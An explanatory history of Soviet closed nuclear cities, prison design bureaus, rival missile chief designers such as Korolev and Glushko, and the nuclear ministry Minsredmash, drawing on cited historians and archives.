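# Soviet closed cities and secret design bureaus: how the USSR isolated its weapons researchers

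## What was closed in the Soviet Union, and how

A closed city was a Soviet settlement that outsiders needed permission to enter and, at first, residents needed permission to leave. The best-known closed cities made nuclear weapons. The government began building them in 1946, in the forests of the Urals, Siberia and the Volga region, and left them off public maps until after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Closed cities were one part of a larger system for isolating weapons workers. From the 1930s, the state also put arrested engineers to work in prison workshops, concealed laboratories in ordinary cities under mailbox numbers, and kept foreigners out of whole industrial centres.

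The system depended on rules for passes, guards, the vetting of staff and the handling of papers. Insiders called these rules the "regime of secrecy", or just "the regime". The public did not know the term. In *Secret Leviathan*, a history of Soviet secrecy, Harrison found almost no trace of it in Russian books published before 1987.

### Four kinds of closure

Officials and historians have used the word "closed" for very different places. The most isolated were the fenced cities, where homes, schools, shops and the secret plant all lay inside a guarded perimeter and even Soviet citizens needed a pass to enter. All ten nuclear cities were fenced. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, planners chose dense forest deep in the interior to hide the plants from spies and improve their chances of surviving an atomic attack.

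Most closed settlements, though, were military and did no research. Katagiri, in *冷戦の内部構造* ("The Internal Structure of the Cold War"), sorts the secret cities into industrial towns, bases for missiles and nuclear submarines, and test ranges. Russia's first law on closed cities, passed in 1992, applied to 47 settlements. In *Paradoxes of Population Accounting of Closed Cities in the USSR*, Raisikh (2024) counts 37 of them under the Defence Ministry and only 10 under the atomic ministry.

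Many weapons scientists lived in open cities and worked there in secret institutes, where the isolation began at the door. The buildings stood on ordinary streets and the staff went home at night, but each institute's postal address was a number. The Moscow institute that led the development of solid-fuelled missiles, for example, was post box 2227, according to *The numbered factories and other establishments of the Soviet defence industry* (Cooper, Dexter and Harrison, 1999).

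Some large cities were closed only to foreigners. Soviet citizens could come and go in Perm, which made artillery and aircraft engines, and in Vladivostok, the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet. Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a provincial capital, was closed in the same way. In *Atomized urbanism*, a study of how the closed cities began, Siddiqi (2021) describes Dnepropetrovsk, a centre of missile production in Ukraine, and the northern city of Severodvinsk as closed cities that do not strictly belong with the fenced ones. In memoirs, "closed" can therefore mean a big city with few foreigners, such as Dnepropetrovsk, or a place inside a double fence, such as Sarov.

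The oldest of these arrangements was the prison workshop, or *sharashka*, where arrested scientists and engineers did technical work under guard. From at least the 1930s, the security police ran their own factories, laboratories and building sites with prison labour and numbered them in a separate series. They also attached design offices to ordinary defence plants. Cooper and colleagues mention one at a shipbuilding industry factory in Zelenodolsk.

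Siddiqi argues that the fenced cities inherited physical isolation and a language of euphemism from the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps. The link is direct in the building of the cities, because prisoners did much of the work. At least 15 of the 114 Gulag camps supplied labour to nuclear sites, by Bukharin's figures. At least one leading design bureau also grew out of a prison-era organisation. KB-1, which developed Moscow's anti-aircraft missiles in the early 1950s, began as Special Bureau No. 1 of the security police. The parallel is weaker for the nuclear scientists, who came as salaried employees rather than prisoners, after colleagues had recommended them and the police had vetted them.

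### Ministries, institutes, bureaus and factories

The Soviet state owned nearly every factory and laboratory in the country and ran them through ministries in Moscow, each responsible for a branch of industry. Several ministries did defence work, including those for aircraft, armaments, shipbuilding and radio equipment. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the most urgent projects bypassed the ministries. Special administrations directly under the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, handled nuclear weapons, uranium mining and the air defence of Moscow. In June 1953 the nuclear programme got its own ministry, which was given the deliberately dull name Ministry of Medium Machine Building (Minsredmash).

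A weapon usually passed through three sorts of organisation before reaching the armed forces. A scientific research institute (NII, from its Russian initials) did the research and testing. A design bureau (OKB), under a chief designer, turned the results into a working prototype. A series factory then made the weapon in quantity. A bureau and factory could be close together and still have separate identities on paper. In Dnepropetrovsk the missile plant was factory no. 586 and its design bureau was OKB-586, but the plant's mail went to post box 186 and the bureau's to post box 203.

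The nuclear programme divided the same sequence among whole cities. Physicists in one city designed a warhead, reactors or enrichment plants elsewhere supplied the plutonium or uranium, and workers in another city assembled the warhead. Hardly anyone at any one site needed to know much about the others.

Secrecy also separated government departments from each other. Harrison describes a dispute in August 1948, when the Finance Ministry was drawing up the national budget and asked the Interior Ministry to confirm how many camp prisoners and guards the state was paying for. The Interior Ministry refused, saying that too many people in the Finance Ministry and the banks would see the figures. Harrison concludes that Soviet departments were as closed to each other as the state was to the public.

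The Communist Party and the security police both worked across these barriers. The Party's Central Committee and regional branches, together with the Council of Ministers, decided who went to work at the nuclear sites. The security police investigated the candidates and watched them afterwards. This police force changed its name many times. It was the NKVD in the 1930s, the MGB from 1946 and the KGB from 1954, and historians often use "KGB" for the force in every period.

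Harrison writes that from 1922 every Soviet enterprise, office and institute also had to keep a secret department, called the First Department from 1965. Party members staffed it and the police regulated it. *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) describes instructions of March 1948 that formally put the department under the head of the organisation, who therefore had staff working to someone else's rules.

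### Names and numbers

After the 1917 revolution, the new government nationalised the aircraft factories and numbered them for convenience, though people went on using the old company names for some years. In 1927, as fear of war grew, officials drew up a single list of defence plants, numbered 1 to 56, and from then on the numbers were used for secrecy. Cooper and colleagues have traced 607 different factory numbers, the highest being 1127. At the end of the 1940s, even the factory numbers disappeared from print, and mailbox numbers came into use alongside them.

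In unclassified documents, a closed city had the name of a larger town in the region followed by a number. Arzamas-16, for example, was about 75 km from Arzamas. A distance of 50 to 100 km was typical, according to the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, so postal workers could route letters without the name revealing where the city was. Reporters from the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun visited three of the cities in June 1992 and learned that the number came from the nearest branch post office (*ロシア核秘密都市概要*, "Outline of Russia's Secret Nuclear Cities", 1992). The numbers were therefore not a running count, and the name Arzamas-16 does not imply that there were cities called Arzamas-1 to Arzamas-15.

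Several of the closed cities' present names date from the Soviet period. A decree of 17 March 1954, which Siddiqi cites, created Novouralsk, Zheleznogorsk, Seversk, Ozersk and Lesnoy. These names were for internal use for the next forty years, and the general public learned them only after the Russian government declassified the closed cities in January 1994.

A single site could have several names and numbers. Sarov was factory no. 550 of the ammunition industry during the Second World War. It then housed the design bureau KB-11 and the Interior Ministry's construction project no. 880, and was also known as Arzamas-16. The Interior Ministry numbered its projects separately from the defence plants, which confuses even specialists. Cooper and colleagues think that Nikolai Simonov, a leading Russian historian of the arms industry, mixed up the two series. American intelligence analysts added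 more names by calling sites after places they could find on a map, so Ozersk appears in their reports as Kyshtym and Snezhinsk as Kasli.

### The ten nuclear cities

Bukharin gives these dates and functions for the ten cities. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which has a raised share of the isotope U-235, are the two materials that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb.

| Soviet name | Present name | Founding date | Main function |
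|---|---|---|---|
| Arzamas-16 | Sarov | 1946 | Weapons research and design; warhead assembly |
| Sverdlovsk-44 | Novouralsk | 1946 | Highly enriched uranium |
| Chelyabinsk-40, later Chelyabinsk-65 | Ozersk | 1947 | Plutonium; nuclear components |
| Sverdlovsk-45 | Lesnoy | 1947 | Highly enriched uranium until the late 1950s, then warhead assembly |
| Tomsk-7 | Seversk | 1949 | Plutonium; highly enriched uranium; nuclear components |
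| Krasnoyarsk-26 | Zheleznogorsk | 1950 | Plutonium |
| Zlatoust-36 | Trekhgorny | 1952 | Warhead assembly |
| Penza-19 | Zarechny | 1955 | Warhead assembly |
| Krasnoyarsk-45 | Zelenogorsk | 1956 | Highly enriched uranium |
| Chelyabinsk-70 | Snezhinsk | 1957 | Weapons research and design |

Only Sarov and Snezhinsk designed weapons. The other eight were factory towns, though with large engineering staffs.

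Some of the dates are disputed. Katagiri puts Penza-19 in 1954 and Chelyabinsk-70 in 1955. Much of the disagreement probably arises because authors count from different events, since years could pass between the decision to build, the start of construction, the legal grant of city status and the closure of the city. Zarechny (Penza-19), for example, appeared under its own name as an ordinary town in the published 1959 census, but Raisikh dates its closed zone to a decree of March 1962, which would mean it was closed seven years after it became a town.

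### How many people, how many cities

Sokova's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* quotes a figure of about 600,000 people living and working in the ten nuclear cities when the Soviet Union collapsed. Estimates for all the closed settlements together are rougher. *Архипелаг «ЗАТО»* (1997) ("The ZATO Archipelago") puts the population of the 47 settlements that were closed in 1992 at around 1.5 million. ZATO is the Russian abbreviation for "closed administrative-territorial formation", the legal term for a closed city since 1992. When the state statistics office first published figures for these cities, as of January 1995, more than 1.1 million people seemed to appear in the statistics for the first time.

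Soviet statisticians included the inhabitants of closed cities in the census but added them to the totals of open ones, sometimes in a different province. Raisikh worked out where many of them had been counted by comparing the official results of the 1989 census with corrected figures that the statistics office released in 2003. The corrected population of Chelyabinsk province, which contains Snezhinsk and Trekhgorny, was about 74,000 higher. The corrected figures for Novosibirsk and Orenburg provinces were lower by 45,000 and 30,000, which together almost exactly match the Chelyabinsk increase. A later report by the Chelyabinsk statistics office confirms that the census had counted Snezhinsk and Trekhgorny outside the province, but it does not name the provinces that received them.

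Across Russia, Raisikh's figures imply that the 1989 census counted some 400,000 inhabitants of the nuclear cities in the wrong region. The error affected 14 regions, the same number that the demographer Mark Tolts had examined in *Population Trends in the Russian Federation* (2008). Over the whole post-war period, Raisikh identifies 89 cities whose official populations included hidden people who lived elsewhere. Researchers who trusted the official totals later wrongly concluded that some of these cities had shrunk in the 1990s.

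The number of closed cities depends on the year and the definition. There were 47 in 1992, 42 in 2001, 45 in 2009 and 38 in 2019. Siddiqi attributes the changes to administrative definitions rather than physical changes in the towns. On the Arctic coast, for instance, a single formation called Alexandrovsk now includes three naval towns. None of these counts includes the big cities that were closed only to foreigners, or the secret institutes in open cities.

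### How historians know

Before 1991, Western writers relied on defectors, informed guesswork and slips in the Soviet press. Cooper compiled a private register of numbered factories from newspaper notices of medals awarded to their directors. For the years 1930 to 1941, scholars knew of 3,990 published decrees by the central government and its main economic committee. After the archives opened, Harrison reports, they learned that the total was 32,415, of which more than 5,000 were top secret.

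The richest source on the nuclear cities is a ten-volume collection of documents on the Soviet atomic project, including letters, decrees and minutes from the top of the programme, which the Russian Academy of Sciences published between 1998 and 2009. But the volume on the atomic bomb stops in 1954, and for later decades historians rely more on memoirs, local histories and foreign intelligence. Memoirs by plant managers and designers are often the only record of how people experienced the rules. These managers and designers wrote decades after the events, and some had enforced the rules they describe.

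Bukharin shows that by 1965 US analysts had correctly identified every Soviet site that produced plutonium or enriched uranium but could not reliably tell what went on inside the buildings. This limits the value of declassified American intelligence estimates as a source. Cooper and colleagues rank Soviet official documents first for reliability and Western intelligence reports well below them.

The archives have never opened completely. In 1999 Cooper and colleagues described documents that researchers could study but not cite, or cite but not quote, and some military settlements still had a numbered address and no public name. Other gaps may be permanent. No historian has found the instructions for spreading the closed cities' inhabitants across the census, and Raisikh suspects that there were none and that each regional statistics office decided for itself where to hide them.

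## Aircraft and missile design bureaus, from prison workshops to anonymous chief designers

The security police were isolating engineers by arresting them long before the government fenced off its first nuclear city. The Communist leadership distrusted "bourgeois specialists", experts trained before the revolution, and prosecuted them in the first Soviet show trials in the late 1920s. Before the first, the Shakhty trial, the secret police arrested 53 specialists and accused them of counter-revolution. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia’s century of scientific autarky*, 20 admitted guilt, 11 received death sentences and five were shot.

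The country still needed what such people knew, so from about 1930 the police put some of them to work in prison workshops nicknamed *sharashki*. The name comes from criminal slang for a band of thieves and, according to the reference article *Sharashka*, implied a badly organised, improvised outfit. Prisoners who did weapons work escaped hard labour, and for many experts the choice was obvious, according to Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki*. The ordinary camps worked prisoners to exhaustion on starvation rations and released many on the verge of death to keep the mortality figures down, according to Golfo Alexopoulos's research, summarised in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (David-Fox, 2016).

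Sometimes the secret police seem to have arrested specialists in order to use them. David-Fox cites research by Siddiqi showing that the police, believing forced labour to be almost free, singled out people in useful professions and "recruited" geologists for mining projects by arresting them. With the aircraft designers, however, the arrests seem to have come first, and the workshop was a way to salvage talent that the state had already locked up. David-Fox leaves open how much of the wider system was planned.

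### TsKB-29

Andrei Tupolev was the leading Soviet aircraft designer, and his aircraft had set 78 world records, when the police arrested him in 1937. He was falsely charged with selling military secrets to the Nazis. According to Russian Life's *Andrey Tupolev*, Stalin soon realised that he needed the imprisoned designers, and in late 1938 he authorised a special prison camp at Bolshevo, near Moscow, to develop new bombers. Tupolev had by then spent about a year in Moscow's Butyrka prison. The aviation history *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (2016) describes other arrests at design bureaus, an aviation institute and an aircraft factory. Many of the people arrested, including colleagues of Tupolev, were executed.

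Tupolev's new workplace was Central Design Bureau No. 29 (TsKB-29), which belonged to a technical department of the NKVD, the security police under Lavrenty Beria. The department drew its staff from prisons and camps around the country, including Leonid Kerber, an engineer who later became Tupolev's deputy. The police arrested Kerber in April 1938, and in August an NKVD board sentenced him to eight years for sabotage and agitation. According to the Iofe Center's *Kerber Leonid Lvovich*, he was in a camp in the Arkhangelsk region until early 1940, when the police moved him to TsKB-29.

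Much of what outsiders know about the bureau comes from Kerber's memoir, which circulated as *samizdat*, uncensored writing copied and passed on privately. OSA Archivum's *Tupolevskaia Sharaga* (1971) preserves a record of it, and Kerber's *Stalin's aviation gulag* (1996) is an English edition. Kerber was Tupolev's friend as well as his colleague, so he is a better witness to daily life in the bureau than to who deserved the credit for its aircraft. HistoryNet, drawing on the memoir, describes teams working under guard on orders that Stalin sent through Beria, with about 150 specialists under Tupolev.

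The prisoners designed two of the main Soviet bombers of the Second World War, the Pe-2 and the Tu-2. Tupolev led the design of the Tu-2. Vladimir Petlyakov, also a prisoner, led the design of the Pe-2, which bears his name, though HistoryNet credits it to Tupolev's group. Prisoners also improved existing aircraft at Special Design Bureau No. 16, in an aircraft engine factory in Kazan, where they modified a standard piston engine and developed small rocket engines, which they mounted on the Pe-2.

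Freedom was the main incentive. Kerber was released in May 1941 and stayed on at TsKB-29 as a civilian employee, doing the same work. Documents at the Iofe Center show how a later group was released. On 16 June 1943 the head of the NKVD department in charge of the prison bureaus wrote a character report on Mikhail Tsirulnikov, an imprisoned artillery designer. Two days later Beria asked Stalin to amnesty Tsirulnikov and five other artillery designers who had particularly distinguished themselves, and to strike out their convictions. Release alone did not remove a conviction, and Kerber was not officially rehabilitated until 1992, after decades as deputy to a well-known designer.

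The aircraft are the best argument that the prison bureaus worked, but they do not show that imprisonment helped, since Tupolev's team had been building record-breaking aircraft before the police broke it up. The state lost a year of Tupolev's work and nearly two years of Kerber's, and it permanently lost the work of the people it shot. David-Fox calls the belief that forced labour was cheap an "illusory trap", and the hidden losses were especially high when the prisoners were scarce specialists.

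The department that ran the prison bureaus lasted from 1938 until 1953, when Stalin died and the whole camp system began to shrink rapidly. By then the state had other ways to isolate specialists. Starting on 22 October 1946, it had deported German aviation engineers to Soviet plants (Sobolev and Khazanov, *German Specialists in the USSR*), and it was staffing the fenced nuclear cities with salaried scientists. Since before the war it had also been releasing successful prisoners and employing them, so a secret bureau could evidently keep an engineer like Kerber without imprisoning him.

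### Korolev's bureau and the Council of Chief Designers

Two former prisoners came to dominate the missile industry. Sergei Korolev, who later directed the building of the first Soviet intercontinental missile and the first satellite, met the engine designer Valentin Glushko at a state rocket institute in the early 1930s. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014), a study of the Soviet Moon rocket, describes how the authorities forced the two men to denounce each other on false charges of sabotage during the Terror of the late 1930s. Both went to the Gulag and later worked together in a prison camp for engineers, where Korolev was Glushko's deputy.

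After the war both men helped search German industry for missile technology. Korolev's team began inside NII-88, a research institute founded in 1946, and became a separate design bureau, OKB-1, in 1956. OKB-1 was in Kaliningrad, a Moscow suburb that shared its name with the Baltic port. Glushko's bureau, OKB-456, was in Khimki, another suburb.

The missile designers had little influence at first, far less than the nuclear physicists, because their early rockets were short-range descendants of the German V-2. That changed on 20 February 1956, when Korolev's R-5M missile carried a live nuclear warhead 1,190 km to a test range, the first test of its kind anywhere. A week later Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, visited Korolev's bureau with several other senior officials. Khrushchev recalled that they walked around the rocket "like peasants at a bazaar". From then on, according to Khrushchev's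 son, Korolev could telephone the Soviet leader directly.

A chief designer's power went well beyond engineering. Korolev decided the overall layout of a missile, invited other bureaus to compete for its parts and lobbied the Kremlin for the next project. Siddiqi compares OKB-1 to a large Western aerospace firm and calls the major bureaus fiefdoms that depended on winning large contracts. Although the state owned both the customer and the supplier, the armed forces often had several competing proposals for the same weapon, and designers exaggerated performance and promised unrealistic delivery dates to win.

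No chief designer could build a missile alone, however, and Korolev could not give orders to the others. The Council of Chief Designers brought together the six people whose organisations supplied the main parts. Korolev was responsible for the whole missile, Glushko for engines, Nikolai Pilyugin for inertial guidance, Mikhail Ryazansky for radio guidance, Viktor Kuznetsov for gyroscopes and Vladimir Barmin for the launch site. A joint recommendation from the six carried weight with the ministries. In the spring of 1958 Korolev pressed the other five to sign a report supporting liquid oxygen as the propellant for his next missile, the R-9, and they reluctantly did so.

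The dispute continued after the signing. Glushko had accepted the engine contract unwillingly, and in November 1959 Korolev wrote to Leonid Brezhnev, who oversaw missiles for the Communist Party, asking to replace Glushko with Nikolai Kuznetsov. This Kuznetsov, not to be confused with the Council's gyroscope expert, designed aircraft engines and had no experience of rockets. Glushko protested to the Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that coordinated weapons work across the ministries. In January 1960 the head of the defence industry told Korolev that Glushko's engines would stay.

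Almost none of this was visible to the public. NASA still describes Korolev as "the mysterious Chief Designer" in its summary of *Rockets and People*, the memoirs of his deputy, Chertok, and the names of some people in the Moon programme remained classified into the late 1980s. Secrecy was uneven, though. Tupolev and Petlyakov had their initials on their aircraft, and when Khrushchev visited Britain in 1956, he introduced the physicist Igor Kurchatov to Winston Churchill as the man who made the Soviet hydrogen bomb. One of Korolev's engineers remembered him warning the staff, before their first joint project with the nuclear scientists, that publicity had spoiled the scientists. He advised humouring them until the missile designers could show who was in charge.

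The state rewarded the missile designers without making them famous. In April 1956 the six Council members and Korolev's deputy Vasily Mishin became Heroes of Socialist Labour, the highest civilian honour. In October 1957, the month the first satellite was launched, Korolev received a doctorate without writing a dissertation, over the objections of several academicians. Khrushchev gave each of the six a country house that December, and in 1958 the Academy of Sciences elected 13 leading rocket designers. These honours gave Korolev standing among scientists and officials, but ordinary readers of the Soviet press could not see it.

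### Dnepropetrovsk: a missile city without a fence

Korolev's strongest early rival, Mikhail Yangel, headed OKB-586 in Dnepropetrovsk, a city closed only to foreigners. Yangel used propellants that could stay in a missile for long periods, which suited the armed forces better than Korolev's liquid oxygen. Early versions of Korolev's R-7 intercontinental missile took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch.

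The state protected the city's secrets without a perimeter. Barring foreigners made it harder for spies and diplomats to look at the missile plant or meet its staff, while post-box numbers and passes protected the work inside. The ban on foreign visitors did not keep out foreign culture, and Sergei Zhuk's history of the city, *Rock and Roll in the Rocket City*, covers the influence of the West there from 1960 to 1985.

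Isolating the missile industry would probably have been impractical anyway. The Moon rocket alone involved more than 500 organisations, and the bureaus needed constant contact with engine, guidance and aircraft factories in established industrial cities. It was easier to isolate a plutonium plant in its own town in the forest.

Dnepropetrovsk kept its political connections after it was closed. Brezhnev had been a regional Party secretary there, and Siddiqi gives Yangel's connection with the city as an example of the personal networks that influenced weapons contracts. By the early 1960s a third designer, Vladimir Chelomey of OKB-52, was competing with Korolev to build missiles and spacecraft. The officials who judged their proposals knew missiles well but had little experience with space. They often approved several projects for the same purpose because they feared offending a designer's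 patron.

### The argument over the Moon rocket

The Moon programme turned this competition into a national problem. In June 1960 the Party and government approved a rocket with a launch mass of 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes, which Korolev's bureau was to build. The first version, the N-1, was due by 1962. Korolev had persuaded the leadership partly by listing military uses, such as space battle stations, that the military had never requested. At a meeting that September, a general in charge of buying missiles asked what military purpose a 75-tonne spacecraft could possibly have.

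Korolev and Glushko then fell out over the propellants. Korolev wanted to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away unless it is kept extremely cold. Glushko wanted nitrogen tetroxide and a fuel called UDMH. Both can be stored near room temperature, and they ignite on contact, which makes the engines simpler to start. But they are highly toxic and less efficient, so a rocket can carry less for the same mass of propellant.

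In July 1962 an expert commission under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, spent two weeks on the dispute. Siddiqi gives the prices that the two sides put forward, in roubles per tonne:

| Propellant | Glushko's price | Korolev's price |
|---|---:|---:|
| Liquid oxygen | 41 | 110.2 |
| Kerosene | 39 | 79.6 |
| Nitrogen tetroxide | 55 | 181.4 |
| UDMH | 1,800 | 2,142.6 |

Korolev's prices for liquid oxygen and nitrogen tetroxide included overheads, but on either set of figures UDMH was by far the most expensive item. Glushko argued that refrigeration would cancel out the saving. Korolev replied that the R-9 programme had already developed the cooling equipment, and that nitrogen tetroxide would need temperature control too, because temperatures at the launch site in Kazakhstan went far outside the range in which it stays liquid. He put the initial investment at 8.1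 million roubles for his engines and 18.9 million for Glushko's.

Glushko maintained that toxic propellants had poisoned nobody where crews strictly followed the rules. This was a narrow defence, because in October 1960 Yangel's R-16 missile had exploded on the pad and killed nearly 90 people, many of them through exposure to its propellants. Glushko had a stronger case on engine reliability. His earlier attempt at a large liquid-oxygen engine had failed when violent oscillations destroyed one test model after another. Korolev said a more efficient type of engine, using staged combustion, would avoid the problem. American engineers then considered staged combustion beyond the available technology.

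The commission voted unanimously for liquid oxygen, but Glushko refused to build the engines. Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his country house and tried to reconcile them, but failed. The contract to build engines for the largest Soviet rocket went to Nikolai Kuznetsov's bureau, which had never flown a rocket engine and was based in Kuibyshev, nearly 1,000 km from Moscow.

Even then the government had not fully committed to a landing. Korolev presented his plans to Khrushchev in June 1963, but according to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*, Khrushchev became less enthusiastic when he heard they would cost the equivalent of $40 billion. He promised a full programme only in March 1964. The Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* later put the cost of the landing project at 4.5 billion roubles, or about $5 billion at the official exchange rate. The two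 figures differ so much that they probably covered different things, and neither reliably measures what the programme cost.

Meanwhile Chelomey was working on a separate flight around the Moon on his own UR-500K rocket. NASA's *Challenge to Apollo*, Siddiqi's longer history of the Soviet space programme, describes an attempt to bring the two efforts together. Leonid Smirnov, chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, told Korolev and Chelomey to study whether one spacecraft design could serve both the flight around the Moon and the landing. The minister responsible for missiles then set up yet another working commission to examine both bureaus.

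Glushko also kept opposing the N-1 from outside. He offered his engines to Yangel for a rival rocket, demanded a new study of the N-1 with his own engines, and joined Chelomey in proposing another giant rocket that would supposedly beat the Americans. The government funded their rocket while hundreds of organisations were already building the N-1, and abandoned the proposal only in 1968. The N-1 flew four times in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and every flight ended in an explosion. The government suspended the programme in 1974.

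### Conflict, money or secrecy?

Soviet participants and journalists have usually blamed the quarrel between Korolev and Glushko, which deprived the N-1 of the country's most experienced rocket engine designer. But Korolev died in 1966, before the rocket first flew, and a personal feud does not explain how a state employee could defy a unanimous commission and the head of government for years.

Glushko could do so because the military needed him. His storable-propellant engines powered the missiles that the Strategic Rocket Forces were buying in large numbers, so his bureau did not depend on the Moon programme for work. The technical dispute also reflected the two men's priorities. Both saw possible uses for their designs in space and in the military, but Korolev put space first and Glushko put the military first. After taking charge of Korolev's old organisation in 1974, Glushko proposed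 a new family of giant rockets with liquid-oxygen and kerosene engines, so his earlier objections had been less absolute than he made them sound.

Encyclopedia Astronautica describes the N-1 as late, short of funds and low in priority compared with the American Saturn rocket, and caught up in the designers' disputes. Two successive defence ministers opposed paying for Moon flights. Glushko's missile engines took up most of the capacity at the premier test site, and Kuznetsov struggled to get access. The N-1's managers also decided against building a stand to test the whole first stage on the ground, with its two dozen or more engines firing together, so the first full test of that stage was a launch.

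Yet the state was not short of money for rockets in general. In the late 1960s Chelomey and Yangel fought over the next generation of intercontinental missiles so bitterly that insiders called it the "little civil war". Brezhnev could not choose between them and spent billions of roubles on similar missiles from both. Divided spending is therefore a better explanation than a lack of money. The government had created powerful rivals and could not make any of them stop. Its own remedy supports this explanation, since in 1966 the Military-Industrial Commission required designers to circulate a detailed technical case for a new weapon before they approached the top leaders.

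Secrecy alone explains much less of the N-1's failure. The atomic bomb project was at least as secret, and it succeeded with almost unlimited resources and, in its early years, no competing laboratory. Korolev and Glushko had also built the R-7 and launched the first satellite in secret. The N-1 did get an expert review, from a commission that included seven full and nine corresponding members of the Academy, but no one could enforce the result.

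Secrecy made bad claims harder to challenge. Soviet officials could not easily tell approved American projects from speculation in the American press, and designers took advantage of this. In the propellant dispute, Glushko told officials that the United States was urgently moving to storable propellants, while Korolev told the commission that 95 per cent of American engine work used liquid oxygen. Both could cite American examples because missiles and space rockets had different needs.

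Secrecy also kept the failure from the taxpayers and engineers who might have learned from it. In 1974 the American broadcaster Walter Cronkite concluded that the Soviet Union had never been in the Moon race. The journalist Sergei Leskov tried repeatedly to publish an account of the N-1, but the censors turned him down. It appeared in *Izvestiya* in August 1989, fifteen years after the programme stopped, and was how most Soviet readers first learned of the rocket.

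## Minsredmash, the ministry that ran the nuclear programme

Korolev and Glushko could defy each other, an expert commission and even Khrushchev, because each had his own bureau and customers. In the nuclear programme, by contrast, one committee controlled the money, mines, laboratories and factories from August 1945, and it reported directly to Stalin. In 1953 most of this passed to a new ministry, Minsredmash, which made the country's nuclear warheads and later designed reactors for ordinary power stations. Until 1984 the ministry also employed the officials who supervised nuclear safety.

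### The edict of 20 August 1945

Soviet physicists had been working towards a bomb since early 1943 at Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow, which still had only about 100 staff in 1944. Two weeks after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin signed a secret edict that created a nine-member Special Committee under Lavrenty Beria. Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were the only physicists on it, and the other members were politicians, industrial managers and security officials. Kramer's *Documenting the Early Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program* gives the full text of the edict in English.

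The edict set up two bodies under the committee. A Technical Council of 11, most of them physicists, examined research plans and designs. The First Chief Directorate ran the institutes, design offices and factories. Its head, Boris Vannikov, gave up his post as munitions minister to take the job. Vannikov and Avraami Zavenyagin, an NKVD general, sat on the committee and both bodies under it, so they helped examine plans, approve them and carry them out.

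The committee was in charge of research, building plants, making bombs and the search for uranium, including deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia "and other countries". Other government departments had to obey its orders, and it took matters that needed a government decision straight to Stalin. It had its own staff and its own account at the State Bank, and the state planning agency had to create a special directorate to serve it. The national budget listed its costs only as "special expenditures" of the State Defence Committee, Stalin's wartime cabinet.

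Under Point 11 of the edict, no organisation or individual could interfere in the Directorate's work or "demand information" about it without special permission from the State Defence Committee. A separate clause excused the Directorate and its enterprises from registering their staff with the financial authorities. The nuclear programme thus had a written right to refuse requests for information, whereas the Interior Ministry had to argue its case when it refused to give the Finance Ministry its prisoner numbers in 1948.

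Point 13 put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs, including the work of military intelligence. He therefore both received the stolen American designs and directed the people who used them.

In November 1945 Kapitsa wrote to Stalin asking to leave the bomb programme, partly because he did not get on with Beria, who ran it. He argued that Beria's approach was "beyond our means" and that a methodical programme could build the bomb quickly and cheaply. Kapitsa left within months, and nobody tried his alternative.

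### From committee to ministry

Bukharin gives several reasons why the security police played such a large part in the early programme. The programme had top priority and needed absolute secrecy, and the police had money, materials, prisoners and managers known for getting things done. They could also set up their own laboratories. The institute that worked out how to produce and process plutonium began in 1944 as NII-9, inside the NKVD, and joined the main programme only in October 1945.

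Beria's colleagues in the leadership arrested him on 26 June 1953, less than four months after Stalin's death, and a decree of the same date founded Minsredmash. The government then dissolved the Special Committee and moved its staff and organisations to the new ministry. Purges removed many security officers, and the programme began to look more like the other arms ministries.

Minsredmash was still unusually self-sufficient. A missile bureau such as Korolev's depended on engine and guidance designers it did not control, whereas Minsredmash had almost the whole production chain under one minister. Besides the ten closed cities, a Federation of American Scientists list of the ministry's sites includes institutes for materials and electronics, and an organisation, Eleron, that specialised in security. Uranium came from abroad as well as from Soviet deposits, and eastern Germany became by far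 the largest supplier.

The ministry also moved its own people from site to site. Valentin Muravyov, the first director of its nuclear power station near Leningrad, had started up nuclear sites in the Urals and Siberia and brought his core staff from there. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) quotes the station's head of personnel, who recalled that three-quarters of the staff already had experience before the first reactor started. Such people had good reasons to stay, since nuclear specialists had job security and high pay until the market reforms, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Junior staff had faced harsher conditions in Stalin's time. Physics Today compares the early programme to a feudal society, in which the weapons designers lived like nobles while recent chemistry and physics graduates received serious overdoses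 of radiation.

Reliable figures for the ministry's budget and output are scarce, partly because so few people inside it had them. Mikhail Gladyshev, a former chief engineer of the plutonium plant in Ozersk, recalled that only the director knew the production plan and that typists made only one copy of each document. The arsenal held about 120 bombs in the year Stalin died. In 1966 the government approved a plan to build 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear power stations by 1977, and two-thirds of that capacity was to come from reactors of a Minsredmash design.

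### Slavsky's 29 years

The ministry had four heads in its first four years. Yefim Slavsky, one of the programme's early managers, took over on 24 July 1957 and remained until 22 November 1986, according to Wikipedia's *Ministry of Medium Machine Building*. He served under every Soviet leader from Khrushchev to Gorbachev. Two major nuclear accidents happened during his tenure: a waste tank explosion at Chelyabinsk-40 two months after he started, and the Chernobyl disaster seven months before he left.

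Slavsky had direct access to the leadership. On 30 October 1961, during a Communist Party congress, he and Marshal Kirill Moskalenko flew north to watch the test of a 50-megaton bomb from an aircraft several hundred kilometres away. An account published by the Cold War International History Project (1994) reproduces their telegram to Khrushchev, which reported that the test had succeeded and that they were returning for the congress.

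### Who could inspect the ministry

The Party leadership and the KGB could both look inside Minsredmash, but neither specialised in technical safety. Nuclear power stations gave the Ministry of Power a stake in safety as well. Under a decree of September 1966, Minsredmash was responsible for the reactor design, the working drawings, the fuel and the reprocessing of spent fuel, while the Ministry of Power was to build and run the stations. The exception was the Leningrad station, which Minsredmash kept for itself.

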